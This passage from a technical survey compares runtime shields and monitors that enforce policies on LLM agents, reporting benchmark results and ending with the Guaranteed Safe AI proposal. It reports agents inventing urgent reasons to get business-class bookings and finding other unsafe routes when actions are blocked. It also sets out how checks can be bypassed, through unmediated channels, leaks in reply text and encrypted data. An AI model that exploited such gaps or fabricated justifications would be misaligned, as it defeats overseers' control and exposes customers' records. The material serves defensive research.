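Agent-C adds each proposed call to the history of the run, and a solver, rather than a language model, checks the result against the rules. On retail and airline tasks, agents built on open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec, 74% with DynaGuard (a language model that judges each call) and 100% with Agent-C. A solver that refuses every forbidden call should score 100% if the formulas express the policy, so this result mainly confirms that the formulas are right and the software works. The effect on usefulness is more informative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%.

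The source of a label also matters. When a booking system required an urgent reason for business class, agents without a shield often invented one. MENTOR has a language model extract the reason from the user's request before the first tool call, so nothing the agent writes later can change that label. The language model can still misread the request. Anand and colleagues found that small commercial models labelled well enough, while open-weight models struggled unless fine-tuned for the task.

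### Checking the current step and planning ahead

Suppose the company uses the automaton with the states Clean and Exposed, and the agent must also answer an outside supplier's question before it ends its session. A guard that checks only the current call lets the agent read a customer record first, because reading breaks no rule. The agent then cannot finish its task without causing an error, because it still has to answer the supplier. A shield that solves the game forbids reading records until the agent has sent its answer.

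AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and Agent-C check only the step that the agent proposes, though they may use the history of the run to do so. They do not solve a game. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, looks ahead, also without solving a game. It records runs of an agent, describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. From these frequencies, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

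Without the monitor, a simulated household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%, while warning it reduced them to 14.1% and 47.7%. The agent can ignore warnings, so they don't enforce safe behaviour. Unlike a game, which covers everything an agent could do, the prediction describes what this particular agent usually does, so a new language model or a different prompt can make it wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task, although their formula requires between 530 and 100,000 for a guaranteed accuracy of 0.1 in the household tasks.

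MENTOR solves a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. The solution is a strategy template that marks unsafe calls and calls that make progress on unfinished duties. When the shield blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests an allowed call instead. Another version changes the probabilities of the model's next words, much as STARs changes a policy's action probabilities.

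The table gives results for Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, on two sets of office tasks. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in compliance with the manual in all five attempts. The standard errors are 5 to 7 points. In Progent, one of the guards compared, a language model can rewrite the rules during a run.

| Guard | Operations tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
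| None | 51 | 16 |
| DynaGuard | 28 | 19 |
| Progent | 47 | 21 |
| AgentSpec | 62 | 19 |
| MENTOR, changing word probabilities | 57 | 25 |
| MENTOR, giving written advice | 72 | 40 |

The comparison with AgentSpec is the most informative, because Anand and colleagues used the same translation process to produce its rules and their own. It doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead, though, because only MENTOR gave advice and used a language model to interpret the tools' outputs. The advice clearly matters, since agents without it often repeated blocked calls until they ran out of steps. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by misapplying a confirmation rule.

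The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the game. In these tests, after 25 calls the shield let the agent end its session even if duties remained. The rules come from language models, which translate the manual into formulas, test them on example runs and revise them until the results agree. This process does not prove that the formulas match the manual. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls translation the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

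The same review cites *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study in which blocking unsafe actions was rarely enough for agents to complete tasks safely. It counts a task as safely completed only if the agent reaches the goal without breaking a policy. When 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

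A game also depends on what the tools do after a call. *Soteria* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool, with one condition on the tool's inputs and another relating its outputs to those inputs. A contract for the email tool might specify that messages go only to the listed addresses. If the mail server also sends copies to an archive run by another company, the contract is false, and a plan that relies on it can leak records even if the agent follows every rule.

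### Whether every action passes through the shield

The tank has one valve, so the shield can sit directly in front of it. An agent may be able to send data by email, through a web browser, from a script or by saving a file in a shared folder, and its shield must cover every such route. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines it as checking every access to every object, including repeat attempts.

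The proof in *CONTINUITY* (2026) covers only the channels that require a valid permit. When the experimenters opened a direct path around the checker, the forbidden effect occurred, although every mechanism on the normal path still worked correctly. An agent's replies can also bypass a checker. MENTOR checks tool calls but not the text that an agent writes to a user, so an agent that talks to outside customers could reveal a record in its answer without making a forbidden call.

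Checking at a lower level closes many of these gaps. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or contact a server, before they take effect. When the agent runs "python report.py", the monitor can observe which files the script opens and which server it contacts, however the script is written. The automaton with the states Clean and Exposed needs only those two facts. System-call monitoring helps less with the exact rule, because if the script encrypts its data, the system call does not show whether the data includes a customer record.

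A language model decides whether to allow requests that AgentBouncer's preset profile does not cover, and the monitor reuses those decisions for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one file to everything in a folder, so one wrong decision can expose files that the model did not evaluate.

A monitor can delay its decision on some actions. *Kairos* (2026) describes applying an agent's file changes to a copy that only the agent can read, so that the monitor can approve or discard them later. The monitor can use this time to find out more about an ambiguous action. A message to an outside party cannot be recalled, so the monitor has to decide before the message is sent.

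Even a checker with a machine-checked proof relies on some unproven judgements. The Lean proofs for the core of *Agenra* (2026) do not cover the behaviour of external tools or the verdicts of programs that scan content. The core can confirm that a human reviewer approved an action, but not that the approval was right.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm that others can check. A shield is a small instance of this scheme, with its environment model as the world model, its specification automaton as the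 safety specification and the game-solving algorithm as the verifier.

They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for systems that could do great harm, because tests are weak evidence of how a system will behave in conditions that differ from those tested. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

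The proposal's most demanding requirement is that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For the company's rule, the model would have to include what colleagues do with the agent's emails. If the model allows any colleague to forward anything, the agent cannot safely send customer records even to the people who need them. If the model assumes that colleagues never forward records, it will sometimes be wrong. The tank's maximum inflow raised the same conflict between a safe model and a useful one, but there the width of the pipe set a limit, and no comparable physical limit applies to what colleagues do with emails.

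Dalrymple and colleagues relax the requirement in two ways. The world model need only overestimate the possible effects where this is feasible, and it can be a probability distribution over many models, which gives a bound on risk instead of certainty. But a bound calculated from a set of models can fail if none of them is close to the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, but this argument applies equally to a world model fitted to past data. Bridges are an easier case because the weight of traffic does not change in response to the engineers' calculations, while people do respond to what an agent does.

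A similar objection applies to the specification, because a rule such as "never cause harm to a person" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm for a particular setting.

Narrowing the setting also makes the world model easier to build. For example, a company could specify that no customer record passes through its network gateway in readable form. The world model then needs to describe only the gateway and the programs behind it, which engineers can inspect, and can leave out what colleagues do with an email. However, the guarantee no longer covers a record that somebody reads out over the telephone.
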